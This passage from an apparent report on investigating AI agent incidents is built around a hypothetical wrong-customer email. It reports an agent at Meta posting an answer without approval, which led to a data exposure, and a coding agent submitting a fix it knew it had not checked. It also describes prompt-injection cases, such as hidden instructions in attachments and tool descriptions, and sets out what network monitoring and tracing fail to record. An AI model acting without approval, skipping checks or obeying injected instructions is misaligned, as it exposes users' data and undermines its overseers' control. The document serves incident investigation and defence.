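The entries on the list describe different aspects of an incident, so several can apply to one event. Goal Hijack covers what happened to the agent's objective, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities covers where the weakness was, and Cascading Failures covers how the damage spread. If an attacker hides an instruction in the description of an MCP server's tool, both Goal Hijack and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities apply. A team can still use the list to plan its defences despite this overlap, but anyone counting incidents needs a rule for choosing between entries.

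The US research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists attackers' goals, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and their techniques, including prompt injection. ATLAS can describe EchoLeak in detail, but it has no natural category for an honest programming error or a misreading.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers failures in systems where several agents work together, whether or not anyone attacks them. The paper identifies 14 types of failure from about 150 transcripts and groups them under poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. The retailer has only one agent, so only parts of MAST could apply to it. Inadequate checking is the most obvious, since neither a person nor another program checked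 whether the email's contents matched the customer who would receive it.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, label everything an agent does, including what it does correctly. Their taxonomy, Act·onomy, divides 10 main actions, such as retrieving, planning, evaluating and executing, into 46 narrower actions and then 120 specific ones. They built it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 35 research papers.

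Labels for ordinary actions can reveal a failure that no single step makes obvious. In one run that Gao and colleagues examined, a coding agent tried to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. It concluded that its changes had worked, planned to test them, recognised that it could not run a Django server, and submitted the changes anyway, and the fix failed. Together, the four labels describe an agent that knew it should check its work but submitted it unchecked. Act·onomy could similarly show whether the retailer's agent checked whose orders it was reading before it wrote the email, but if the agent skipped that check, the labels would not explain why.

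### The wrong email under three schemes

The table classifies the retailer's incident once for each of the four candidate causes. "Loosely" marks categories that fit only if their definitions are stretched somewhat.

| Candidate cause | Ezell and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | OWASP's agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in the attachment | Contextual: malicious information. System: scaffolding did not filter it. Cognitive: understanding or decision-making | Input Interpretation, loosely | Agent Goal Hijack |
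| Changed database tool | Contextual: tool did not work as expected. Cognitive: execution, because the agent ignored a warning sign in the result | Tool Invocation, caused by External API Instability | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, but only if someone tampered with the tool |
| New model version | System: training data, feedback or learning methods. Cognitive: depends on what the new version did | LLM Interaction Faults, loosely | No clear entry |
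| Plain misreading | Cognitive: observation or understanding | No clear category | No clear entry |

The OWASP label depends mostly on whether somebody acted maliciously. A company that used only that list to record incidents would have a clear category for the email if an attack caused it, but might leave it out otherwise. The fault taxonomy works best for the changed tool, where a programmer could find and repair a specific piece of code. Only the three-factor framework gives every candidate explanation a label, and that label always includes a cognitive error because the model wrote the email in each one.

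Some labels are the same whatever the cause. The harm is the disclosure of personal data. Nobody authorised that disclosure, although the agent's credential permitted the query. In all four cases, the agent also had excessive access to a tool, which Ezell and colleagues list among the contextual factors. A credential that could read only the orders of the customer on the ticket would have prevented the email in every case. The retailer could therefore fix that weakness on the first day, before anyone had established the cause.

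The arguments of the database call narrow the choice between the rows, but each candidate also needs its own evidence:

- **Hidden instruction:** The original attachment and the text that the scaffold extracted from it would show whether there was an instruction. Its presence would not prove that the model obeyed it. The case becomes much stronger if the instruction asked for the orders on a certain street and the agent's query named that street.
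- **Changed tool:** The supplier's change history would show when the filter changed. A query for one customer that returned 40 rows would show that the change affected this run.
- **New version:** The version identifier in the model's reply would show that the model had changed, but not that the change mattered. To say whether training data or a learning method was responsible, an investigator would need the provider's own change log, which the retailer is unlikely to see.
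- **Misreading:** The agent's written reasoning might name the wrong customer. Without that, only elimination is left.

The person who assigns a label may therefore need evidence that someone else holds. The retailer can probably establish "tool did not work as expected" by itself, because it has the query and the rows. It can't establish "learning methods" without help, so it should leave the system factor as unknown.

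### Do people agree on the labels?

Researchers usually measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into "attack" and "accident", and each labels 50 of them as attacks. They would agree on about 50 incidents by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

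| What the raters labelled | Who compared labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a project counts as agent software (Shah and colleagues) | Two people, first round | 0.32 |
| The same question after they refined the criteria | Two people, second round | 0.83 |
| Type of project (Shah and colleagues) | Human raters | 0.86 |
| Failures in multi-agent transcripts (Cemri and colleagues) | Human raters | 0.88 |
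| Main action in 50 sentences (Gao and colleagues) | Two people | 0.87 |
| Narrower action in the same sentences | Two people | 0.72 |
| Main action (Gao and colleagues) | An LLM and a person | 0.74 |
| Narrower action | An LLM and a person | 0.71 |

Most of these high agreement figures were measured after the raters had discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Even on the fairly simple question of what counts as agent software, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.83 after such discussion. An incident team that applies one of these taxonomies without that step should expect agreement closer to first-round levels.

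Agreement also falls as labels become more specific, as the two human agreement figures for Act·onomy show. Database maintainers could reasonably require the broad label in every case and the narrow one only when the evidence is good.

None of these figures measures agreement on the cause of an incident. Shah and colleagues resolved disagreements about the fault labels through discussion and report no kappa for them. Ezell and colleagues do not report having several people apply their framework to the same case. They could not choose between two explanations for EchoLeak, which suggests that the cognitive category would be the hardest to agree on. A high kappa would show only that raters apply the definitions in the same way, and if the only available record is a misleading advisory, they can all reach the same wrong answer.

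### One label or several?

Suppose the supplier changed the filter, so the query returned 40 rows. The new model version then picked one, although the old version would have asked for clarification. The scaffold sent the email without checking it, and the broad credential made all of this possible. Had any of these conditions been different, the customer would not have received a stranger's order history. If a database recorded only "tool failure", its readers might conclude that the retailer had nothing to fix.

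Real incidents can also result from a combination of causes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. If so, no single change can be labeled the cause.

One reply to this objection is to record several labels, each with a confidence level. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 entries, already labels each entry using both OWASP lists, MITRE ATLAS and NIST's risk management framework. However, those labels may describe a single cause in four vocabularies. Several labels from the same scheme are more useful for recording a chain of causes.

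The retailer might record 95% confidence that the changed tool contributed, 40% that the new model version did and 2% that a hidden instruction did. The figures need not add up to 100%, because causes can combine. The record does need to state the claim each figure refers to. The retailer can be almost certain that the model version changed, but the 40% is its confidence that the old version would not have sent the email, which is much harder to know.

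Shah and colleagues calculated how often particular symptoms and root causes occurred together in past cases. When dependencies failed to install, the cause was a change in those dependencies in 26 of 28 cases (93%), which can help an investigator decide where to look first. When an agent behaved oddly without an obvious crash, the most common cause was trouble keeping track of the agent's state, in 12 of 24 cases (50%). That figure is little help with the wrong email, because it comes from so few faults, mostly in a different kind of software. Shah and colleagues also warn that these patterns do not establish causes.

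Recording several labels per incident can also distort comparisons. If a database adds up labels, a carefully investigated incident with five contributing factors will count five times as much as a poorly investigated one with a single label, and companies that investigate thoroughly will seem to have more problems. The database can avoid this by counting incidents separately from factors. It should also store the order in which the factors acted, since a list of factors alone would not show that the tool returned 40 rows before the model chose among them.

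Confidence figures can also hide a lack of evidence. An investigator might assign 50% to each of two explanations for why Copilot obeyed the hidden commands, either because the transcripts support both or because no transcript was available. Obtaining the transcript would be an obvious next step only in the second case, so the investigator should record in the entry what evidence the figure is based on.

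## What does network monitoring see of an agent's run, and what does it miss?

An investigator who has no transcript may still have network records, because routers, name servers and proxies keep logs for other purposes, such as finding faults and spotting break-ins. *Network-layer monitoring* means observing the traffic between machines. It shows which addresses communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged, but it shows the content only where someone decrypts it.

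For the retailer's wrong email, such records would show most of the run's steps as exchanges between machines, but little about why the email contained another customer's orders.

### Five places to record traffic

A *flow record* summarises one connection by listing the two addresses, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction (a packet is a small block of data sent over a network). Routers produce these records in formats such as NetFlow. The records are small and leave out the content of the traffic, so a company can keep them for months, and they intrude on privacy less than any other record described here.

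Flow records are also coarse. Software often keeps a connection open and sends several requests through it, so the retailer's three model calls might appear as one flow. Busy networks may record only a sample of packets. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of logging one packet in 1,000. At that rate, an exchange of 30 packets, which could easily carry a short email, has about a 3% chance of appearing in the records.

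Name lookups add the identity of the service. Before a program connects, it usually asks a Domain Name System (DNS) server to turn the service's name into a numeric address, and the server can log who asked for which name and when. The name matters because unrelated services often share addresses on a content-delivery network, a set of servers that many websites rent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a detector for agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. When a provider used a shared network, the detector could link a connection to that provider only for the one to five minutes that the computer stored the lookup.

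A DNS server's own log lasts longer, but it doesn't show how many connections, if any, followed a lookup, because machines cache the answer and reuse it for a while. The log also lists the sites that employees' machines looked up, which could include a clinic or a trade union, so a company that keeps it should limit who can read it and for how long.

Model providers encrypt connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), as ordinary websites do, but the first messages of a connection are partly readable. The client's opening message usually names the server in plain text and lists the encryption options the client supports. Methods such as JA3 and JA4 turn such details into a fingerprint of the client's networking library. A fingerprint might show that a Python program opened the connection instead of a browser, but not which of several similar Python programs it was. The server's name is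 becoming harder to see because a newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides it. Canale and Soulis note that, according to the standard, DNS queries or the server's address may still reveal the name.

To recognize the names and addresses that belong to AI services, a company needs a list of them, and somebody has to keep it current. Canale and Soulis compiled 184 entries in nine categories, and an earlier version of their list lacked one of the address ranges that Anthropic uses. They note that Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps, which matches traffic logs against a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications, can't discover an application that isn't in the catalogue. Even a current list may not identify the model, because some agents use an aggregator, a company that resells many providers' models, and the traffic then shows only the aggregator's name.

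A company can't avoid this work by looking for agent-like behaviour instead. Canale and Soulis define an agent's *behavioural twin* as the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. They ran 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads, among other programs, five times each on one workstation. Two simple rules, which looked for a program that held an encrypted outbound connection and also ran commands, flagged every twin. Their detector, which also checked which service the program was using, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the runs. This was a small test of the researchers' own tool, but any rule that considers only a program's behaviour has to give the same result for two programs that behave the same way.

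A *decrypting proxy* records far more. It sits between the company's machines and the internet, decrypts and reads the traffic, then sends it on over a second encrypted connection. It can store whole prompts, replies, tool arguments and database rows. The company has to install its own certificate on every machine so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real server. Some programs accept only particular certificates and stop working until they are exempted from decryption, which means the proxy can't read their traffic.

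The privacy risk is high because the proxy handles passwords, access tokens and private messages along with the agent's traffic. If the retailer stored everything, the archive would contain another copy of the 40 rows from the customer database, and probably the token that gives access to them.

A *model gateway* is a service that forwards calls to model providers. The operator can usually send calls through it by changing one setting in the scaffold. The gateway can then record each prompt and reply, the model version that answered and the amount of text processed, in a form that is easier to search than a proxy's archive. It does not record calls that programs make directly to a provider, or connections to databases and mail services. Somebody also has to update it when providers change the format of their calls, and if an outside company hosts it, that company also holds customers' data.

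Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical in cases such as a bank using agents to take on new clients. They recommend more detailed logging for riskier agents. For a small deployment, storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, and protecting the logged text would be harder. If each of the retailer's runs produced 100 kilobytes of text, 1,000 tickets a day would add up to only 100 megabytes.

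### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the words in a message but not its size or timing. Language model providers often *stream* replies, sending each piece of text as the model produces it. TLS adds a nearly constant number of bytes to each piece, so an observer can estimate the length of each piece, as well as the pauses between them.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether packet sizes and timings are enough to identify the topic of a conversation. They had a language model generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and asked the model under test each version 100 times. For comparison, they asked it 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, holding back a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing, and repeated the procedure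 for 28 models.

McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers on two properties. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and *recall* is the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged. On a measure that combines the two across all thresholds, where 100% is perfect, the best classifier exceeded 97% for 17 of the 28 models. They then projected performance if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. Also for 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall, so an observer would raise no false alarms but would miss 80% to 95% of the conversations about money laundering.

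That projection is sensitive to a single false alarm. For OpenAI's o1-mini, estimated precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, and one false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions would be enough to produce this drop. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target, that rate gives 4.3 false alarms per target, while 50% recall finds half a target on average. Precision is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3), or about 10.5%. A test of this size with no false alarms therefore can't distinguish perfect precision from much lower precision. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

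OpenAI and Microsoft have since added text of random length to streamed replies. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the combined score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. They also tested sending several words at once and inserting dummy packets, both of which reduced the leak but didn't remove it.

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they pause for tools and return files. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and hosted agents. An agent that made an image, for example, sent a text description, paused, and then sent a large burst of data. Their classifier assigned traffic to one of five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents was in use with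 86.7% accuracy, though only when every agent in the test had appeared in its training data.

Over time, these guesses add up to information about a person. Zhang and colleagues used records of agent use by simulated people to guess each person's occupational group from 12 options. The right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When they included occupations with less use for language models, the figure fell to 58.9%. A company that stores detailed traffic timings should therefore treat them as personal data, even if it never decrypts the traffic.

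Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, examined the traffic between agents and models. They also sent 60 prompts to each of ten models in 100 separate sessions, for a total of 60,000 exchanges, and their classifier recognised the model with 97.7% accuracy. In another test, teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, such as coding and contract analysis, so guessing the kind of task would be right 10% of the time. Traffic from the whole team identified it about 85% of the time. Traffic from one agent identified it 66.5% of the time when all the agents communicated directly and 78% when a central planner coordinated them.

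These results come from favourable conditions. The classifier chose from a fixed list of answers, and the observer could tell where each run's traffic began and ended. A retailer's server might handle dozens of tickets at once, so an observer would first have to work out which packets belonged to which ticket. Every agent also used the same small model, running on the researchers' own server. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when Pouryousef and colleagues trained the classifier on one way of organising a team and tested it on the other.

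The three studies mainly concern eavesdroppers, who have no better evidence than network traffic. A company investigating its own agent usually has better evidence. Knowing that a run looked like "database work" would help it very little, because it needs to know whose orders the database returned.

### What decryption doesn't reveal

A decrypting proxy largely solves the problem of encrypted content. In the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic's model read a page and submitted a form on the same website, so flow records and name lookups could hardly have distinguished the tip from an ordinary visit. Decrypted traffic would have shown the submission and its text. A proxy does not close the gaps that have causes other than encryption.

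One reason network monitoring misses part of an agent's run is that some of the work never leaves the machine. The retailer's policy search runs on the same server as the scaffold, so it creates no traffic for a proxy to decrypt. The same is true of files that an agent opens locally and of MCP servers that run as subprocesses. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The model can also run locally, and then network traffic may show no sign of an agent. A company needs operating-system tracing to record this local activity directly.

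The proxy may still record some local work indirectly. At step 4, the scaffold sends the policy passage to the hosted model, and the proxy can store that prompt. But the prompt contains only what the scaffold put in it, so if the search returned five passages and the scaffold passed on one, the proxy's record would lack the other four. There is a similar gap when employees use laptops outside the company's network, unless the proxy's software runs on the laptops.

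Tools that the model's provider runs are also outside the operator's network. If the retailer had let the provider call the supplier's database server directly, step 5 would have taken place between the provider and the supplier, and a proxy at the retailer could have recorded only the provider's account of the call. Some agents, including a coding agent from GitHub, run entirely in the cloud, so the customer's network may carry little more than the request and the result.

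Reads of internal data are a harder problem because the agent has permission to make them. A query that returns 40 rows uses the same address, account and type of connection as one that returns a single row. Monitoring only where the company's network meets the internet would miss reads between two internal machines. A proxy inside the network could record the rows, but identifying the query as wrong would also require knowing which customer wrote the ticket.

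### The exposure at Meta

In March 2026, an agent at Meta contributed to an incident in which the harm stayed inside the company. The Information first reported it in Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal communications and an incident report. According to the article, the agent acted without approval, and employees could then access company and user data they were not authorised to see.

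NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* describes an incident that began when an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without asking the engineer for permission. The answer was wrong, and when an employee followed it, large amounts of data became available to engineers who should not have had access. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level.

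Most accounts put the exposure at about two hours, although ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted longer. Meta told reporters that nobody had mishandled user data. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) adds that, according to Meta, the data did not leak outside the company. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

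Meta disputed the extent of the agent's role, with a spokesperson saying that it had only answered a question and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have prevented the exposure with further checks. This is compatible with the original report, in which nobody had approved the agent's post but a person made the change that exposed the data. There may also have been other causes, since Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* mentions unspecified additional issues in Meta's internal report.

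It is unclear how Meta noticed the exposure. NDTV gives its severity and duration but not how it was detected, and Srikumar and Nguyen write only that it lasted two hours "before it was caught". An automatic check may have caught it fairly quickly, or an employee may have happened to notice something that looked wrong. These would lead to quite different conclusions about Meta's monitoring.

Network records would probably have been a poor way to find this incident. If the data stayed inside Meta's network, monitoring at the internet boundary would not have recorded a leak. Internal flow records might have shown some employees' machines connecting to certain systems for the first time, but that also happens when people change teams. Meta would have needed the exposed systems' access logs to find out whether anyone had opened the data. No connection between machines linked the agent to the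 exposure, because the exposure happened through a person who read a forum post and followed its advice.

### Which agent acted, and on whose instruction

Network traffic may show that something went wrong without showing which agent run was responsible. Suppose the retailer's server has 20 runs active at once, one per ticket, all using the same database account and the same key for the model provider. A connection from that server to the supplier could belong to any of them. Timing might narrow it down, but only when few runs are active.

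A proxy that decrypted the request would find the shared account's token, which is the same for every run. The latest MCP revision also removed the session identifier that could have linked one client's calls. The operator can solve this by having the scaffold attach a run identifier to each request, but a proxy can't supply a missing one. Canale and Soulis describe the same limit for whole programs. If an approved application and an unapproved script on the same machine call the same provider, network monitoring can't tell them apart, because it records the connection but not the process that opened it.

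Decrypted text also doesn't establish whose instruction the model followed. In the retailer's first model call, a single request contains the system prompt, the customer's message and the text of the attachment. The reply contains a tool call but doesn't identify which sentence in the request led to it. Even if the query closely matched a hidden instruction, the investigator would be inferring from the match that the instruction influenced the model, because the traffic shows only the model's input and output.

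### The wrong email from five vantage points

Suppose the retailer records all traffic that enters or leaves the scaffold's server, and its proxy decrypts every encrypted connection. Tickets come from a separate helpdesk system, and the scaffold sends its model calls through a gateway. The table assumes that no router samples packets, which makes the flow records more complete than they often are.

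| Step | Flow records | Name lookups | Visible part of TLS | Decrypting proxy | Model gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ticket and attachment arrive | Connection with the helpdesk, time and size | Helpdesk's name, if the scaffold fetches the ticket | Helpdesk's name | Ticket and attachment | Nothing |
| 2. First model call | Connection to the gateway, time and size | Gateway's name | Gateway's name | Prompt and reply | Prompt, reply and model version |
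| 3. Policy search | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4. Second model call | More data, perhaps in the same flow | Usually nothing new | Nothing new if the connection stays open | Prompt with policy passage; database request | Same text as the proxy |
| 5. Database query returns 40 rows | Connection to the supplier, size of the reply | Supplier's name | Supplier's name | Arguments and 40 rows | Nothing |
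| 6. Third model call | More data, perhaps in the same flow | Usually nothing new | Nothing new if the connection stays open | Prompt with 40 rows; text of the email | Same text as the proxy |
| 7. Email goes out | Connection to the mail service, time and size | Mail service's name | Mail service's name | Recipient and text | Nothing |

The gateway's record of step 6 contains nearly the whole run. It doesn't show whether the email went out, or whether the scaffold passed on the database request exactly as the model wrote it. The proxy's record of step 5 could show whether the request was changed, since it contains the request that reached the supplier. The supplier's connection to the customer database doesn't pass through the scaffold's server, so only the supplier or the customer-records team could record it.

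Suppose the investigator has only records that require no decryption. All four candidate causes produce the same sequence: a ticket comes in, and the server contacts the model, the supplier, the model again, and finally the mail service. A hidden instruction might add a few hundred bytes to the attachment, but attachments have no standard size to compare it with, and a plain misreading adds nothing an observer could recognise.

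Someone who knew the normal data sizes at steps 5 and 6 might notice that the run was unusual. If one row takes 300 bytes, 40 rows take about 12 kilobytes, and the scaffold sends them all out again in the next prompt. But the extra data would look the same if the supplier's filter had changed, if the model had written too broad a query, or if nothing was wrong and a business customer with 40 orders had written in about one of them.

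If the retailer's scaffold streamed its replies and the retailer had kept detailed packet timings for several weeks, an analyst might be able to see when the provider switched model versions. Two of the models in the study by Pouryousef and colleagues shared the same base model, but one had received further training on scientific reasoning. The classifier still recognised them 100% and 96.7% of the time. However, Pouryousef and colleagues attribute the fingerprint to the whole serving system, so a change of hardware or software at the provider might look similar. The timings would also change for every ticket after the switch, including those that the agent answered correctly.

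Decryption would give the proxy the arguments at step 5, the attachment and the model version, which is in the provider's replies. But if the query was too broad, this data might not show why, because a hidden instruction, the new version or a misreading could each have led to the same query.

### Records that don't depend on the agent

Network records come from different equipment than the logs that the agent and its scaffold write, so they may be intact when those logs are wrong or lost. A bug that makes the scaffold send an email twice might also make it log the email only once, but a complete set of flow records would still show two mail connections. If a container fails and the scaffold's logs are lost, the router still has its records. Investigators can also find missing entries by comparing the times in the two sets of records, if the clocks agree.

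Network monitoring also covers software that nobody set up to keep records. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. A company can't expect to receive logs from such tools, but its DNS records may show that a computer in the accounts department contacts a model provider every ten minutes, all night. The security team can then inspect that computer. The traffic alone doesn't prove that an agent is running, because a program that only summarises documents could produce the same pattern.

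Byte counts can also rule out some disclosures. If the scaffold's server sent only 20 kilobytes to the mail service during the run, the email can't have contained the retailer's entire customer database, even compressed. This would help on the first day, when the retailer has to judge how many people the breach affects and whether the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator applies. Ruling out a disclosure this way requires complete counts, since sampled flow records would support only an estimate.

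Flow records take up little space, so they may also be kept longer than the model provider's copies of the three calls. Months after the email, they could still show when the retailer's server contacted the supplier, how much data came back, and whether similarly large replies had begun before the provider switched model versions. If the large replies had begun before the switch, the new version could not have started the problem, and the retailer would have good reason to ask the supplier what had changed.

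## What do the application's own traces record?

The scaffold's code handles nearly every step of a run, including the policy search that never crosses the network. It can therefore record which ticket each step belonged to and what it returned, but only if somebody adds *instrumentation*, code that records when each operation starts and ends and other details about it.

### How separate operations become one trace

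When the ticket arrives, the instrumentation opens a span for the whole run and generates a random trace identifier. Every later operation gets its own span, which holds the same trace identifier, a new span identifier, and the identifier of the span that started it (its *parent*). If the server is working on 20 tickets at once, the trace identifiers show which run each span belongs to, even though all the runs share one database account. The parent identifiers link each run's spans into a tree.

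Another program can join the trace only if it receives these identifiers with the request. The W3C Trace Context web standard puts them in a line of text named `traceparent`. The line contains a version number, the trace identifier, the calling span's identifier, and a flag for whether the caller is recording the trace.

Ordinary web requests carry `traceparent` in a header, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts it inside the message, in a field named `_meta`. The same method therefore works for local and remote servers, as OpenObserve, a monitoring software vendor, points out. An MCP proposal, now final, fixed the key names in `_meta` because a software development kit that wrote a longer name would break the trace's link with any kit that looks for the short one.

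At step 5 of the retailer's run, the scaffold opens a span for the database call, writes that span's identifier into `_meta` and sends the request. The supplier's server reads the identifier and opens its own span with the scaffold's span as parent. If the two companies combine their records, the supplier's lookup appears directly beneath the retailer's tool call.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

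Traces from different programs are hard to search if each program uses its own names for the same thing. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes *semantic conventions*, agreed names for spans and their attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the basic tree for an agent, with an `invoke_agent` span at the top and, below it, a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

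The table lists the main attributes from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Span | Covers | Attributes expected where available | Attributes that need an opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | The agent's whole run | Agent's name and version, conversation identifier | System prompt, messages |
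| `chat` | One model call | Model requested, model that answered, reply identifier, token counts, reason the model stopped | System prompt, messages in and out, tool definitions |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name and description, call identifier | Arguments and result |
| `retrieval` | One document search | Data source identifier | Search text, documents returned |

The conventions have separate attributes for the model requested and the model that answered, which helps a retailer that requests its model by an alias. The second attribute should hold the model's exact name, but the scaffold can fill it in only if the provider reports it. The recorded provider name is less reliable, because many hosting companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and OpenTelemetry lets the instrumentation record its best guess.

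OpenTelemetry's *MCP* conventions add attributes such as the method called, the protocol version and the address of any resource the client read.

All the AI-specific attributes are experimental, with the status "Development". The few stable attributes, such as the error type, come from OpenTelemetry's general conventions. According to *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, OpenTelemetry moved the AI and MCP definitions to a separate repository in June 2026. That repository still had no official release on 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, by the software company TrueFoundry.

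The attribute names in these traces keep changing, which matters to an investigator searching them. The version history in *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* (2026), by the database company Greptime, shows that version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the model's provider. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing instrumentation should keep using the older names unless the user opts in to the new ones. A company can therefore have both names in use at once, and a search for only one will miss some of its runs. A sudden drop in recorded calls to a provider might only reflect a library update that changed the attribute's name.

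By default, the conventions leave out all instructions, inputs and outputs, because these are often sensitive and large. Developers can record the text on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing. They can also store it elsewhere and put a reference on each span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, follows the conventions and has a separate switch for sensitive data. The tracing that Kludex (2026) proposed for MCP's Python developer kit creates no records until the developer configures somewhere to send them.

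### A trace of the wrong email

Suppose the retailer has instrumented its scaffold and kept the default settings. The trace below uses invented values and shortened identifiers. The supplier's span, f6, appears only if the supplier records and shares it.

| Span | ID | Parent | Start | Duration | Other metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent ticket-agent` | a1 | none | 14:06:41.0 | 21.3 s | Agent version 3.2 |
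| `chat helper-latest` | b2 | a1 | 14:06:41.3 | 3.1 s | Answered by helper-7.1; 2,900 tokens in, 60 out |
| `execute_tool search_policy` | c3 | a1 | 14:06:44.5 | 0.2 s | No error |
| `chat helper-latest` | d4 | a1 | 14:06:44.8 | 2.9 s | Answered by helper-7.1; 3,400 tokens in, 70 out |
| `execute_tool find_orders` | e5 | a1 | 14:06:47.8 | 0.6 s | No error |
| `tools/call find_orders` (supplier) | f6 | e5 | 14:06:47.9 | 0.4 s | No error |
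| `chat helper-latest` | 17 | a1 | 14:06:48.5 | 12.8 s | Answered by helper-7.1; 7,500 tokens in, 310 out |
| `execute_tool send_email` | 28 | a1 | 14:07:01.4 | 0.9 s | No error |

This trace contains two clues even though it records no content. Traces from the previous week would show replies from helper-7.0, so the model changed before the wrong email. The input to the third model call is also 4,100 tokens longer than the input to the second. The model's reply accounts for 70 of those tokens and the database result for about 4,000. If one order usually takes about 100 tokens, the result contained roughly 40 orders. The trace doesn't show whether the model asked for all of them.

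If the trace captured content, span e5 would also include the arguments of the database call. An investigator who found a single customer number there, such as 20417, would suspect the tool, while one who found a street name would turn to the attachment's text in span b2.

| Candidate cause | What metadata shows | What captured content adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in the attachment | Nothing distinctive | The instruction, and whether the query followed it |
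| Changed database tool | An unusually large result | A narrow query that returned other customers' rows |
| New model version | The version that answered | How the model's queries differed before and after the switch, across many tickets |
| Plain misreading | Nothing distinctive | A sound prompt followed by a wrong query or email |

Investigators can therefore use the recorded content to distinguish a changed tool from the other causes fairly well, and it may show that a hidden instruction is very likely or very unlikely. They can't use it to tell whether the cause was the new version or a plain misreading, because a single run doesn't show what the old version would have done with the same prompt.

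### Operations that leave no span

The table has a 0.3-second gap between the start of the run and the first model call, during which the scaffold converted the attachment to text. Nobody had instrumented the converter, so if it had merged two columns of an order form, the trace would contain the garbled text with no sign of where it came from.

Automatic instrumentation reduces such gaps by recording what common libraries do, without any change to the application's source code. *Telemetry that matters* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, recommends it for fast rollouts and for third-party software that a company can't edit. But it can miss code that the retailer wrote for itself. OpenTelemetry notes that applications often run tools directly in their own code, and it encourages developers to instrument by hand whatever automatic instrumentation doesn't cover. This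 takes continuing work, because developers have to map each agent framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes, as a November post by OpenTelemetry (2026) explains.

A missing span is also ambiguous. Another post from the same month warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If the retailer's trace lacked span 28, the investigator would have to check the mail service's log before concluding that the email never went out.

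### Sampling and cut-off results

Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. In *head sampling*, the instrumentation decides at the start of an operation whether to record it. For a model call, OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that should be available for this decision: the operation type, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these distinguishes the wrong email from an ordinary ticket.

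If the retailer keeps a random 5% of its runs, there is a 5% chance that it kept this one. If the supplier's changed filter caused 13 wrong emails, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. Random sampling works well for measuring average response times but poorly for preserving evidence of rare events.

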